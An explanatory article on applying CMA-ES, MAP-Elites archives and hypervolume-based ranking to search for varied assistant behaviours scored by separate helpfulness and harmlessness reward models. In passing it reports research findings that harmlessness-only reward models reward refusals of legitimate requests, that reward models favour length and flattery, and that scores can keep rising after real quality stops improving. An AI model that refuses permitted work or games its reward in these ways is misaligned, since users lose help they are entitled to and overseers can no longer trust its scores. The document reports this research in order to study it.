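# CMA-ES and hypervolume as a search for diverse AI behaviours scored by several reward models

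## What does it mean to search for diverse behaviours with reward models?

Quality-diversity search is a branch of optimisation that looks for a collection of solutions instead of a single best one. The solutions should differ in ways the designer has chosen, and each should be good compared with similar solutions. Researchers have used it to find controllers that make robots move in distinct ways and to generate unusual test scenarios. Reward models are networks trained on people's preferences to give a response a numerical score. If the solutions are settings of an AI model and the scores come from reward models, the search would produce a catalogue of different ways for the AI to behave, with several compromises between the scores for each.

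*Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Zhao and Nikolaidis, 2025) introduced MO-CMA-MAE, an algorithm for searches with several scores. It uses CMA-ES, an optimiser that needs no gradients. Zhao and Nikolaidis demonstrated the full method on mathematical test functions, a simulated arm and video game maps, so using it with reward models is a proposal.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

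Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and paying people to write ideal answers is slow and expensive. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Developers therefore collect prompts, each with a response that a person chose and one they rejected. They take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and train the network to score chosen responses above rejected ones.

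The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. In the version that Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each response has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks a over b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

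The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the triples. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the network ranks it correctly by two points, and 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly by two points, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

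The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and a single score means nothing by itself. The constant can even differ between prompts, because the two responses in a training pair always share a prompt. A search can therefore compare average scores only between solutions that answered the same prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and not a measuring device, to be judged by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

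Developers often want several reward models because the qualities they are looking for conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models, all built on small language models, on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Some were trained on only the helpfulness comparisons, some on only the harmlessness comparisons and some on both. The harmlessness-only models more or less learned to give refusals high scores. On a test of over-cautious behaviour, they picked the right response 98.7% of the time when it was a refusal and 5.8% of the time when it was an answer.

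Training on both parts did not add the two skills together. Of the items that at least one specialist model got right, the mixed models got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Part of that shortfall is expected, because at least one of two specialists with opposite habits will be right on nearly every item, and no single model could match the pair. But the mixed models' scores were also closer to zero on the pairs they ranked correctly, so they separated good responses from bad ones less sharply, which is some reason to keep the scorers separate.

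*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) scores a chat assistant with three pretrained models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and keeps the scores separate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI approach, used in GPT-5, that scores helpfulness and safety separately from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe response has a safety score of zero, so the product is zero however helpful the response is. But a response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.4 gets the same product, 0.36, as one with helpfulness 0.4 and safety 0.9. Choosing between them later requires the separate scores.

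### Objectives and measures: the assistant example

Suppose a chat assistant's behaviour depends on a few dozen adjustable numbers, such as the weights used to blend several adapters, which are small sets of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. A solution is one setting of the adjustable numbers together with the behaviour it produces. The developer evaluates each solution by running the assistant on the same 200 prompts and computing four averages.

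Two of them are objectives, which are scores to maximise. Here they are the average outputs of a helpfulness model, f₁, and a harmlessness model, f₂. The other two are measures, which describe a solution's behaviour. Here they are the average response length in words, m₁, and the average formality on a scale from casual to formal, m₂. No value of a measure is better than another. The developer wants good responses at both short and long lengths, in both casual and formal registers.

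Zhao and Nikolaidis make the same distinction in their video game example, a kitchen game for two cooperating players. Their objectives are to make the maps harder and emptier. They also try to cover every way the players might split the work, from an even division to strict specialisation, without favouring either end of that range.

Any number can serve as an objective or a measure. A company that pays for every word, for example, might make brevity an objective. But reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are better, which is a good reason to treat length as a measure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with a bias towards the styles of particular models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models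 and language-model judges favoured the more verbose response 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. Such surface features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

If length is a measure, short answers compete only with other short answers, so a bonus for length cannot push them out of the collection. The longest answers within the short band still have a small advantage. A bonus for a feature that nobody chose as a measure can still push out answers that lack it. Going by the figures in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the use of lists and headings would have been a better measure to choose than length.

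### Dominance, Pareto sets and the archive

With two objectives, we have to define what makes one solution better than another. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, y dominates x if fᵢ(y) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every i and fⱼ(y) > fⱼ(x) for some j. Here are five solutions for the assistant, with invented scores.

| Solution | Kind of response | Helpfulness f₁ | Harmlessness f₂ |
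|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100–300 words, casual | 4 | 1 |
| B | 100–300 words, casual | 3 | 3 |
| C | 100–300 words, casual | 1 | 4 |
| D | 100–300 words, casual | 2 | 2 |
| E | over 300 words, formal | 5 | 4 |

Setting E aside, B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives. None of A, B and C dominates another, because every gain in helpfulness comes with a loss in harmlessness. A, B and C are the Pareto set of the group, the solutions that no other solution dominates. Their objective values, the points (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), are the Pareto front. The front contains only scores, not solutions one can run. When the objectives vary continuously, the true front can contain infinitely many points, of which a search can return only a finite sample.

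A Pareto front shows the best trade-offs that are attainable, which a scatter of trained models cannot establish. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across its training configurations, changes in safety and changes in helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line, with an R² of 0.77. The line describes only the configurations that the researchers tried. There may be solutions above it that ordinary training did not reach, and a multi-objective search is meant to find them.

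With E back in the set, it dominates A, B and C, so a search that used only the two objectives would discard all three and keep one long, formal style. An archive prevents this. The developer divides the range of each measure into bands, say three for length (under 100 words, 100–300, over 300) and two for formality, which combine into six cells. Each solution goes into the cell that matches its measure values and competes only with solutions already there. E is in a different cell from A, B and C, and all four survive.

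The idea of the archive comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, judged on a single objective. The cells can stand for almost anything. For example, *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) sorts molecules by their number of heavy atoms and the number of bonds between those atoms, on a grid of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells.

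With several objectives, each cell holds its own Pareto set. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes the basic rule, which comes from an earlier algorithm, MOME. A new solution enters its cell if it belongs on that cell's Pareto front, and it replaces any solutions it dominates. If the search found a casual, medium-length solution with scores (3, 4), the solution would enter its cell and replace B and C. A would stay because it is still the most helpful.

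### What a collection offers that one model does not

The most direct benefit is being able to choose between trade-offs after the search. In one task, Kong and colleagues scored responses for helpfulness and safety, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They asked their system how to hack a computer network. The setting picked for helpfulness alone gave operational advice, which scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. The setting picked for safety alone simply refused, and scored 0.30 and 0.79. A balanced setting also refused but pointed to legitimate security resources, and scored 0.65 and 0.74.

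Moving from the bare refusal to the balanced answer lowers safety by 0.05 and raises helpfulness by 0.35. A developer who fixes the weights before training may never learn that giving up so little safety would gain so much helpfulness. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the risk that whoever holds the whole collection can also pick the least safe setting from it, with no further training.

Their collection is a single front without cells, so it offers different compromises between scores but doesn't guarantee variety in style. An archive divided into cells adds that variety. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes how quality-diversity search lets people choose among good solutions afterwards without first turning every preference into an objective. A hospital could choose a solution that makes the assistant formal and brief, and a tutoring service could choose one from the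 same search that makes it casual and lengthy. Training against a reward model, by contrast, tends to narrow the range of a model's responses.

Variety is also useful for testing. A team that has built a filter for harmful responses would want to try it on assistants that are terse, chatty, formal or casual, since a filter tuned on one style may fail on another. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve problems for a language model to train on. Its archive sorts the problems by category, which keeps them varied while the search looks for ones that are hard but solvable. The same procedure could also supply test cases.

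An archive can also show which features the reward models score highly. Mouret and Clune call MAP-Elites an illumination algorithm because the filled grid shows how performance varies with the chosen features, which a single optimum cannot show. Suppose the best harmlessness score in the assistant's archive rises with length in both the casual and the formal cells. The developer then has a reason to check whether longer answers really are safer or whether the scorer has a length bias. The grid alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it records only the best score the search found in each cell. A low score may only mean that the search tried too few answers there, and a high one may come from over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

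### Black-box search

Neural network training usually follows a gradient, a list of slopes showing how the score would respond to a small change in each adjustable number. Black-box search works without a gradient, using only the scores and measures returned for each setting of these numbers it tries. A simple version samples a batch of settings, evaluates them, and draws the next batch near the ones that did best.

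This suits the assistant because one cannot compute slopes all the way from the adjustable numbers to the scores. A reward model is a neural network, so one can compute slopes inside it, but its input is text. If the assistant always picks its most probable next word, a tiny change in the adjustable numbers either leaves the text unchanged or swaps one word for another, so the score either stays the same or jumps. Word counts behave the same way. If another company runs the reward model and returns only a score, even the slopes inside the reward model are unavailable.

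Reinforcement learning can train the assistant despite the missing gradient, by raising the probability of whole responses that scored well. It needs only the scores and the assistant's own word probabilities, and developers routinely train language models with reward models this way. The case for black-box search is stronger when those probabilities are unavailable, or when the reward depends on a solution's place in the collection, such as whether it fills an empty cell. Zhao and Nikolaidis raise the second point against MOME-PGX, a version of MOME that learns a policy gradient for each objective. The gradients help it improve the objectives faster, but the algorithm does not explicitly use them to explore new measure values.

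Black-box search avoids computing gradients but needs more evaluations, and each evaluation of the assistant requires 200 generated responses and 400 reward scores. A search that varies a few dozen numbers blindly, with equal steps in every direction, will use most of its evaluations on changes that do not help.

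## How does CMA-ES learn where to search?

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Like any evolution strategy, it samples random changes to the parameters, scores them and moves towards the better ones. It also keeps a running record of which changes did well, which it uses to set the direction and length of later changes. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the standard version, which minimises an objective function, so the ranking below puts the highest reward first instead.

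CMA-ES draws its samples from a normal distribution with three parts. The mean m, a list of n numbers, is the current best guess. The step size σ (not the logistic function, which shares the symbol) sets the overall width of the cloud of samples. The covariance matrix C, an n-by-n table, sets the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual parameters, and its other entries show which parameters tend to change together. Points of equal probability form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when n is above two.

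Suppose that the assistant blends two adapters, and that a and b are their coefficients, each measured from its best value. The reward is

r(a, b) = −½ (100a² + b²).

The reward curves 100 times more sharply along a than along b, so an error of 0.1 in a lowers the reward as much as an error of 1 in b. CMA-ES is not given this formula. It starts from m = (0, 4) with σ = 1 and a circular cloud, so C has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

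### One generation, step by step

Each generation begins by drawing λ solutions:

x_k = m + σ y_k, where y_k ~ N(0, C).

Here y_k is a random step drawn from a distribution whose shape is set by C. The default population size is λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is the number of parameters, so a search over two parameters draws six solutions. Six plausible draws, sorted by reward, look like this.

| Rank | Step y (a, b) | Solution x (a, b) | Reward |
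|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.9) | (0.1, 3.1) | −5.3 |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.6) | (−0.2, 3.4) | −7.8 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 1.2) | (−0.3, 5.2) | −18.0 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 4.3) | −33.7 |
| 5 | (1.1, −1.4) | (1.1, 2.6) | −63.9 |
| 6 | (−1.4, 0.8) | (−1.4, 4.8) | −109.5 |

The fifth solution made the most progress along b, but it ranks low because it also moved 1.1 along a. It ranks below even the third solution, which moved in the wrong direction along b.

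The mean then moves by a weighted average of the better half of the steps:

ȳ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, m ← m + σ ȳ.

The weight of rank i is proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i, and the weights sum to one. For six solutions, the top three get 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The weighted average step is (−0.02, −0.65), so the new mean is (−0.02, 3.35). Later formulas use μ_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ², which is 2.03 here. It is roughly the number of equally weighted steps that would reduce random variation as much as these do.

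Next comes the step size. CMA-ES keeps a fading sum of its recent moves, which Hansen calls an evolution path, and compares the length of the path with the length it would have if the rankings were random:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) C^(−1/2) ȳ

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)].

If successive moves point the same way, the path is long and σ rises, because fewer, longer steps would have covered the same ground. If the moves cancel, the path is short and σ falls. The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that a move along its long axis does not lengthen the path merely because the cloud is wider in that direction. The square root keeps the path at its expected length, about √n, when rankings are random. The constants c_σ and d_σ control how fast old moves fade and how strongly σ reacts. In the example, the path has length 0.77, below the expected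 1.25, so σ falls to 0.89. The path is short partly because it started from zero.

A second path, without the correction for shape, feeds the covariance matrix:

p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) ȳ

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

The product y yᵀ is a matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of y. Adding it to C widens the cloud along the line through y. The first term of the update shrinks the old matrix a little. The last term, the rank-mu update, widens the cloud along the steps that have just done well. But y yᵀ is the same for a step and its opposite, so this term cannot distinguish steady progress from moving back and forth. The middle term, the rank-one update, can distinguish them because it uses the path, which grows long only when successive moves point in similar directions.

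With the default learning rates for a two-parameter problem, c₁ = 0.155 and c_μ = 0.058, the variance in the example falls from 1 to 0.79 along a and from 1 to 0.94 along b. After six evaluations, the cloud is already 9% longer along b, the flat direction, than along a.

Since 2016, Hansen's full algorithm has by default also given negative weights to the worse half of the steps, which reduces variance along directions that did badly. It also pauses the second path while the first is unusually long, so that starting with a σ that is far too small does not distort C.

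Both the rank-mu term and the paths measure steps from the old mean. Some related algorithms instead measure the spread of the selected points around their own average. Hansen shows that on a constant slope this spread shrinks geometrically in the uphill direction, and such a search can stop well before the top. The spread in that direction grows when it is measured from the old mean.

CMA-ES needs a separate step size σ because C can't safely grow or shrink fast enough by itself. On a round hill the best step length falls by a factor of about 1.28 every n evaluations, and C has to change much more slowly than that to stay reliable.

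### Why the flat direction gets steps ten times longer

The first generation shrank the variance along *a* because solutions far out along *a* were not selected. This continues until the variance along *b* is 100 times the variance along *a*. A typical step is the square root of the variance, so steps along *b* are then ten times as long as steps along *a*.

A simplified kind of selection makes the calculation easy. Suppose that the mean is already at the best setting, and that each sample gets a weight proportional to e^(βr), with β a small positive number, instead of a weight by rank. If v is the variance along a, the density of the samples is proportional to e^(−a²/2v). Multiplying it by e^(−50βa²), the part of the weight that depends on a, gives another normal distribution, in which 1/v has risen by 100β. Along b the same quantity rises by β. Starting from variances of 1, after T generations

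variance along a = 1 / (1 + 100βT), variance along b = 1 / (1 + βT).

The ratio between them starts at 1, reaches 50.5 when βT is 1, and then approaches 100. With more parameters, the inverse of C grows each generation by βH, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) of −r. The minus sign makes the entries of H positive. Eventually the starting value of C stops mattering, and C becomes proportional to the inverse of H.

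The calculation simplifies CMA-ES, which uses ranks, keeps most of the old matrix and moves its mean as it goes. But the same ratio is also an equilibrium for rank-based selection. If u = 10a, the reward becomes −½(u² + b²), which has circular contours, and a cloud ten times longer along b than along a becomes circular too. Once that cloud is centred on the peak, selection affects u and b equally. If the cloud is too wide along a, most of the rejected samples are far out along u, so selection narrows it in that direction.

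*On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies* (Shir and Yehudayoff, 2018) proved part of this. Shir and Yehudayoff drew batches of samples from a circular cloud around a fixed point, kept the best sample from each batch, and computed the covariance of the kept samples. On any quadratic hill, wherever the fixed point lies, this covariance becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian as the batches grow. They add that the necessary batches seem impractically large. Their model also never moves towards the top.

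Kimura and Akimoto (2026), in *Beyond IGO-Flow*, studied a closer relative of CMA-ES that updates both the mean and the full covariance from ranks. They tested it on ten parameters with curvatures from 1 to 10,000. When the mean started close to the optimum relative to the cloud's width, the covariance quickly became a multiple of the inverse curvature. When it started far away, a high learning rate first stretched the cloud badly, but a small enough one avoided this. They proved that the covariance shrinks to zero. They also proved that the mean reaches the optimum, but only by assuming that the cloud's distortion, measured against the curvature, stays below some fixed bound often enough.

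Adapting the cloud's shape lets the search take short steps in steep directions and longer ones elsewhere. With a circular cloud, the assistant's search would need steps short enough for a, so it would move slowly along b. *The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) explains that once C has the right shape, every such quadratic is as easy to search as a round one. Hansen estimates that this reduces the search effort by orders of magnitude on badly scaled problems.

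In practice the steep direction rarely lines up with a single coefficient. Suppose the two adapters do nearly the same thing, so that the reward depends heavily on the sum of their coefficients and hardly at all on how the sum is split. If the curvatures are again 100 and 1, the inverse Hessian has diagonal entries of 0.505 and off-diagonal entries of −0.495. Used as a covariance matrix, it gives the two coefficients equal variances and a correlation of −0.98. The search has learned to raise one coefficient when it lowers the other, and only the off-diagonal entries of C can store that relationship.

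### What ranks give, and what they leave out

CMA-ES uses the rewards only to sort the solutions. Replacing the ranked value with any increasing function of it, such as its double or its exponential, leaves every later sample unchanged. This suits reward models, since their scores have no fixed zero. It also limits the damage from an extreme score, because the top solution in the example gets a weight of 0.64 whether it leads by 0.001 or by 1,000.

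The indifference applies only to the value that CMA-ES ranks, which for the assistant is an average over prompts, not to the individual scores. Suppose one solution scores 0 and 4 on two prompts, while another scores 1.8 on both. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.8. If the developer applies the logistic function to every score before averaging, the averages become 0.74 and 0.86, and the second ranks higher. Rescaling one objective before adding it to another can also reverse the order. Ranking doesn't correct a reward model's mistakes either, since a response that the model wrongly scores highest still ranks first.

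Rotating the search space and the starting point together also leaves the CMA-ES search unchanged in the rotated coordinates, so it makes no difference whether the steep direction lies along one coefficient or a mixture of several. Stretching the space, say by measuring one coefficient in different units, leaves the search unchanged only if the initial C is changed to match. Otherwise CMA-ES has to learn the new shape first. Hansen claims no such invariance for nonlinear changes, so searching over the logarithm of a coefficient is a different search from searching over the coefficient itself.

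Using so little information from each evaluation has a benefit that Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, made precise. An optimiser that learns only the results of comparisons can end in only so many places, whatever the data, and this limits how far it can overfit. Suppose that there are b comparisons with two possible outcomes each, s independent examples, and losses between 0 and 1. The chance that the final loss on the examples differs by ε or more from the loss on new ones is then at most

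2 · 2ᵇ · exp(−2sε²).

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, it allows 283 comparisons while keeping the gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence. With the assistant's 200 prompts, it allows none, so this bound cannot rule out overfitting, though a search on 200 prompts may not overfit. A generation of CMA-ES uses up more of the allowance than a single comparison does, because there are 120 ways to fill the top three places from six solutions. The bound applies only to new prompts scored in the same way, so it can't be used to judge whether the scores are trustworthy.

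### What the method assumes

CMA-ES needs a list of real numbers to vary and a way to rank the resulting solutions. The value used for ranking does not need to have a gradient or even be continuous.

To make progress, CMA-ES also needs a solution's rank to depend on where the solution lies across the width of the cloud, and it needs that pattern to last long enough for the next generation to use. If the cloud is so narrow that all six settings of the assistant produce the same text, the six rewards tie and the order is arbitrary. Hansen designed the updates so that under random ranking the mean, the covariance and the logarithm of σ stay the same on average, so the search wanders without learning anything. With a wider cloud, the same reward might show a clear trend, because the small jumps between texts would matter less than the overall slope. Random error in the scores also weakens the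 pattern. In *Configuration Tuning for ISAC*, Jafari Fesharaki, Mestrah and colleagues (2026) claim only that ranks tolerate moderate noise.

The starting σ therefore matters, and Hansen suggests setting it to 0.3 times the width of the range that should contain the optimum. For adapter coefficients between 0 and 1, that would be 0.3. A few trial samples drawn with that σ would show whether the responses differ.

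*Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) uses smoothness to prove convergence for an evolution strategy that adapts its step size σ but has no covariance matrix. The proof assumes that the function is twice differentiable near a local optimum, that its curvature there is positive in every direction (for minimisation) and that the curvature changes gradually. It assumes almost nothing about the function away from the optimum. If the search starts close enough with a small enough step, then with high probability its distance from the optimum falls, in the long run, by a constant factor per generation. This is because the ranking depends on the landscape at the scale of σ. As σ shrinks, a smooth function looks more and more like a quadratic at that scale, and the search behaves as it would on a quadratic.

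Gissler reports an earlier proof that CMA-ES itself converges at this kind of rate on functions with ellipsoidal contours, and leaves more general landscapes for future work. An assistant whose text changes in jumps meets neither set of conditions, so the case for using CMA-ES there has to come from experiments.

The search may also end at a local optimum. In Gissler's experiments on a function with many dips, runs that started with small steps beside a poor dip settled into it. Hansen recommends larger populations and repeated restarts, both of which require more evaluations.

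### Why learning the shape slows with dimension

For n parameters, C contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, and each generation supplies only a handful of selected steps from which to estimate them. Estimating the whole matrix afresh every generation would take far larger populations. Even on a round hill, Hansen needed μ_eff of about 10n to keep the variances within a factor of ten of each other, and the population is usually about four times μ_eff. CMA-ES instead uses small populations and spreads the estimate over many generations, at the rates

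c₁ = 2 / ((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff)

c_μ = 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff) / ((n + 2)² + μ_eff),

with c_μ capped so that the two never sum to more than one. Both rates fall roughly with the square of n. After 1/(c₁ + c_μ) generations, about 37% of the old matrix is left, so this number is a fair measure of how long the search remembers and how slowly it learns. The default settings give the following values.

| Parameters n | Numbers in C | Population λ | Generations to replace 63% of C | Evaluations |
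|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| 30 | 465 | 14 | 144 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 45,150 | 21 | 8,500 | 179,000 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 million | 28 | 623,000 | 17 million |

For the larger values of n, the last column is close to 2n². A whole search may take more or less than this. A badly scaled problem may need several such periods, while an easy one may be solved before C has changed much, because the mean and σ adapt faster than C does.

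Running more solutions in parallel does not avoid this. A larger population raises μ_eff and c_μ almost in proportion, so the search needs fewer generations but about as many evaluations. Raising the learning rates by hand is risky because C can degenerate. Hansen's rule of thumb for c_μ is μ_eff/n². He found that μ_eff/n^1.5 was already slightly beyond the limit of stability, and he left the best exponent as an open question.

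If a single direction is much flatter than all the others, successive moves keep going the same way along it, and the path p_c lets CMA-ES identify it in a number of evaluations proportional to n instead of n². On other landscapes, one can learn only part of the matrix, as diagonal and limited-memory variants do, or reduce n before the search begins. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) reduced n for a motion planner by describing each sequence of control inputs as a smooth curve. CMA-ES then searched only over the few points that define the curve.

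## How does hypervolume turn several reward scores into one ranking?

CMA-ES ranks solutions by a single value, but the assistant has two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness. Dominance alone cannot rank the solutions because it leaves many pairs unordered. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a front covers, so a search can rank each new solution by how much hypervolume it would add.

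### Volume and improvement

Suppose that one cell of the assistant's archive holds three solutions with scores (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), helpfulness first. The developer picks a reference point below all of them, here (0, 0). Each solution covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores, which contains every pair of scores that it equals or beats. With three objectives the rectangles become boxes. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define hypervolume as the volume of the boxes' union, so overlaps count only once:

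HV(F) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, p], for all p in the front F.

In the example, the covered region is 8 high for helpfulness from 0 to 2, 5 high from 2 to 5, and 2 high from 5 to 8, so the hypervolume is 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 37.

The hypervolume improvement of a new solution y is the difference it makes:

HVI(y, F) = HV(F ∪ {y}) − HV(F).

A solution at (6, 6) adds a strip 3 wide and 1 high above (5, 5) and a block 1 wide and 4 high to the right, so its improvement is 7. It also dominates (5, 5), so (5, 5) leaves the front. A solution at (9, 1) adds a square of area 1 at the helpful end. A solution at (4, 4) lies inside the covered region and adds nothing. CMA-ES would rank the three solutions in that order.

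A solution adds less hypervolume when the front already covers more of its area. (6, 6) would add 36 to an empty cell, 16 to a front of (2, 8) and (8, 2), and 7 if that front also contained (5, 5). A second copy of (5, 5) would add nothing, whereas a fixed weighted sum of the two scores would score the copy as highly as the original.

Hypervolume also favours spread-out solutions. A solution (a, b) between (2, 8) and (8, 2) adds (a − 2)(b − 2) to the hypervolume. If the attainable scores lie on the straight line a + b = 10, this product is largest at (5, 5), halfway between the neighbours. Guerreiro and colleagues report that on any straight front with two objectives, the best set of a given size is evenly spaced. Much less is known about curved fronts and about three objectives.

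### What strict Pareto compliance guarantees

A set of solutions A has a larger hypervolume than a set B if, for every solution in B, A has one that is at least as good on both objectives, but not vice versa. This holds provided that the scores lie above the reference point. The property is called strict Pareto compliance, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that only measures based on hypervolume are known to have it.

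The property matters because some other selection rules can cycle between better and worse solutions. NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective algorithm, compares solutions by dominance first and then prefers those with distant neighbours. Once no member of its population dominates another, it selects by spacing alone. *Uncrowded Hypervolume Improvement* (Touré, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) explains that the algorithm can then replace a good solution with one that an earlier member dominated, and repeat this indefinitely. A rule that accepts only increases in hypervolume cannot return to a worse front.

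A set can have a larger hypervolume than another without dominating it. For example, (6, 6) alone covers 36, while (2, 8) and (8, 2) together cover 28, yet neither set dominates the other. Whether one balanced assistant is worth more than two specialists is a matter of preference. When hypervolume is used to rank them, the result depends on the units of the scores and the position of the reference point.

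### Why weighted sums miss parts of a front

A simpler method is to maximise the weighted sum w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂ for several values of w between 0 and 1, but this can miss useful trade-offs where the front bends inwards. Suppose the attainable front is (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), none of which dominates another. Their weighted sums are 8 − 6w, 4 and 2 + 6w. At every w, at least one of the two ends has a sum of 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects (4, 4). Adding (4, 4) to the two ends still increases the hypervolume by (4 − 2)(4 − 2) = 4.

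A weighted sum can't single out the middle point even on the straight front from the first example. With equal weights, (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2) all tie at 10, and any other weights favour one of the two end points.

If only average scores over prompts matter, the part of a front that curves inward is arguably dispensable. If the developer sends half of the prompts to the (2, 8) assistant and half to the (8, 2) assistant, the average scores are about (5, 5), better than (4, 4) on both. But each user would still get one of two extreme assistants, and anyone who wants a consistently balanced one would have to look for it directly.

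A weighted sum can also give some scores more influence than others even when the weights are equal, because the scores vary by different amounts. *APEX* (2026) describes training an image generator with four scorers, for legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion and aesthetic quality. In a single run with equal fixed weights, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.88, while the aesthetic score rose only from 5.39 to 5.51. Text accuracy varied the most between images, so it dominated the combined signal. In another single run, the method adjusted the weights during training and put the scores on a common scale, and text accuracy reached 0.83 and the aesthetic score 5.92. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (Guevara, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed combination of scores generally favours one trade-off, so repeated samples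 may not cover the front.

### From MO-CMA-ES to COMO-CMA-ES

Igel, Hansen and Roth combined CMA-ES with hypervolume in 2007 in an algorithm called MO-CMA-ES. *Multi-objective Optimization with Unbounded Solution Sets* (Krause, Glasmachers and Igel, 2016) describes it as a population of very small CMA-ES searches, each with its own normal distribution and covering a different part of the front.

MO-CMA-ES first sorts solutions into layers by dominance. The solutions that no other dominates form the top layer, those that only top-layer solutions dominate form the next, and so on. It then ranks each solution within a layer by the volume the layer would lose without it. For (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), these losses are 6, 9 and 6, so (5, 5) ranks first.

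The layers distinguish between dominated solutions, which hypervolume improvement alone can't do. It is zero for every dominated solution, whether just short of the front or far behind it. If a whole generation of samples is dominated, they all tie, which gives CMA-ES no information about where to search next. The two-stage ranking also distinguishes between dominated solutions, but Touré and colleagues point out that it pulls them towards regions the search has already covered.

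A solution at (4, 1) is dominated by solutions at (5, 5) and (8, 2) and is alone in the second layer. The volume it contributes to that layer is the product of its two scores. The product of a and b has slope b in a and slope a in b, so from (4, 1) it rises fastest in the direction (1, 4), which leads straight to (5, 5), where a second solution would add no hypervolume.

Touré and colleagues changed the score for dominated solutions. Their uncrowded hypervolume improvement is

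U(y, F) = HVI(y, F) if no solution in F dominates y,

U(y, F) = −(distance from y to the edge of the region that F covers) otherwise.

The edge of the region is a staircase, and its nearest point to (4, 1) is the inner corner at (5, 2), between (5, 5) and (8, 2). The solution at (4, 1) scores −1.41, the negative of its distance to that corner, and its score rises fastest if it moves towards the corner. That direction now leads to a gap in the front, where a solution at (6, 3), for example, would add 1 to the hypervolume.

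COMO-CMA-ES, the resulting algorithm, runs one CMA-ES search for each solution the user wants. The searches take turns in random order. On its turn, a search samples one generation, scores each sample by U against the current means of all the other searches, and updates its own mean, step size and covariance matrix. Those other means change between turns, so the same sample can get a different score later.

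Touré and colleagues tested COMO-CMA-ES on pairs of smooth quadratic functions, with 5 or 10 parameters, 11 or 31 solutions, and four runs of each algorithm. They compared the hypervolume of the final solutions with the best value known for a set of that size. The gap was several orders of magnitude smaller for COMO-CMA-ES and MO-CMA-ES than for NSGA-II and SMS-EMOA, another hypervolume-based algorithm. MO-CMA-ES was about 30% faster than COMO-CMA-ES on the simplest problem, a pair of round functions with 5 parameters. On a pair with one very steep and one very flat direction, COMO-CMA-ES started slowly and then caught up. COMO-CMA-ES did better than MO-CMA-ES on the remaining problems.

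COMO-CMA-ES does not explicitly optimise the hypervolume of all the non-dominated solutions found during a run, but it came out ahead on this measure almost everywhere. NSGA-II slightly overtook it in one setting, after 7,000 evaluations per search.

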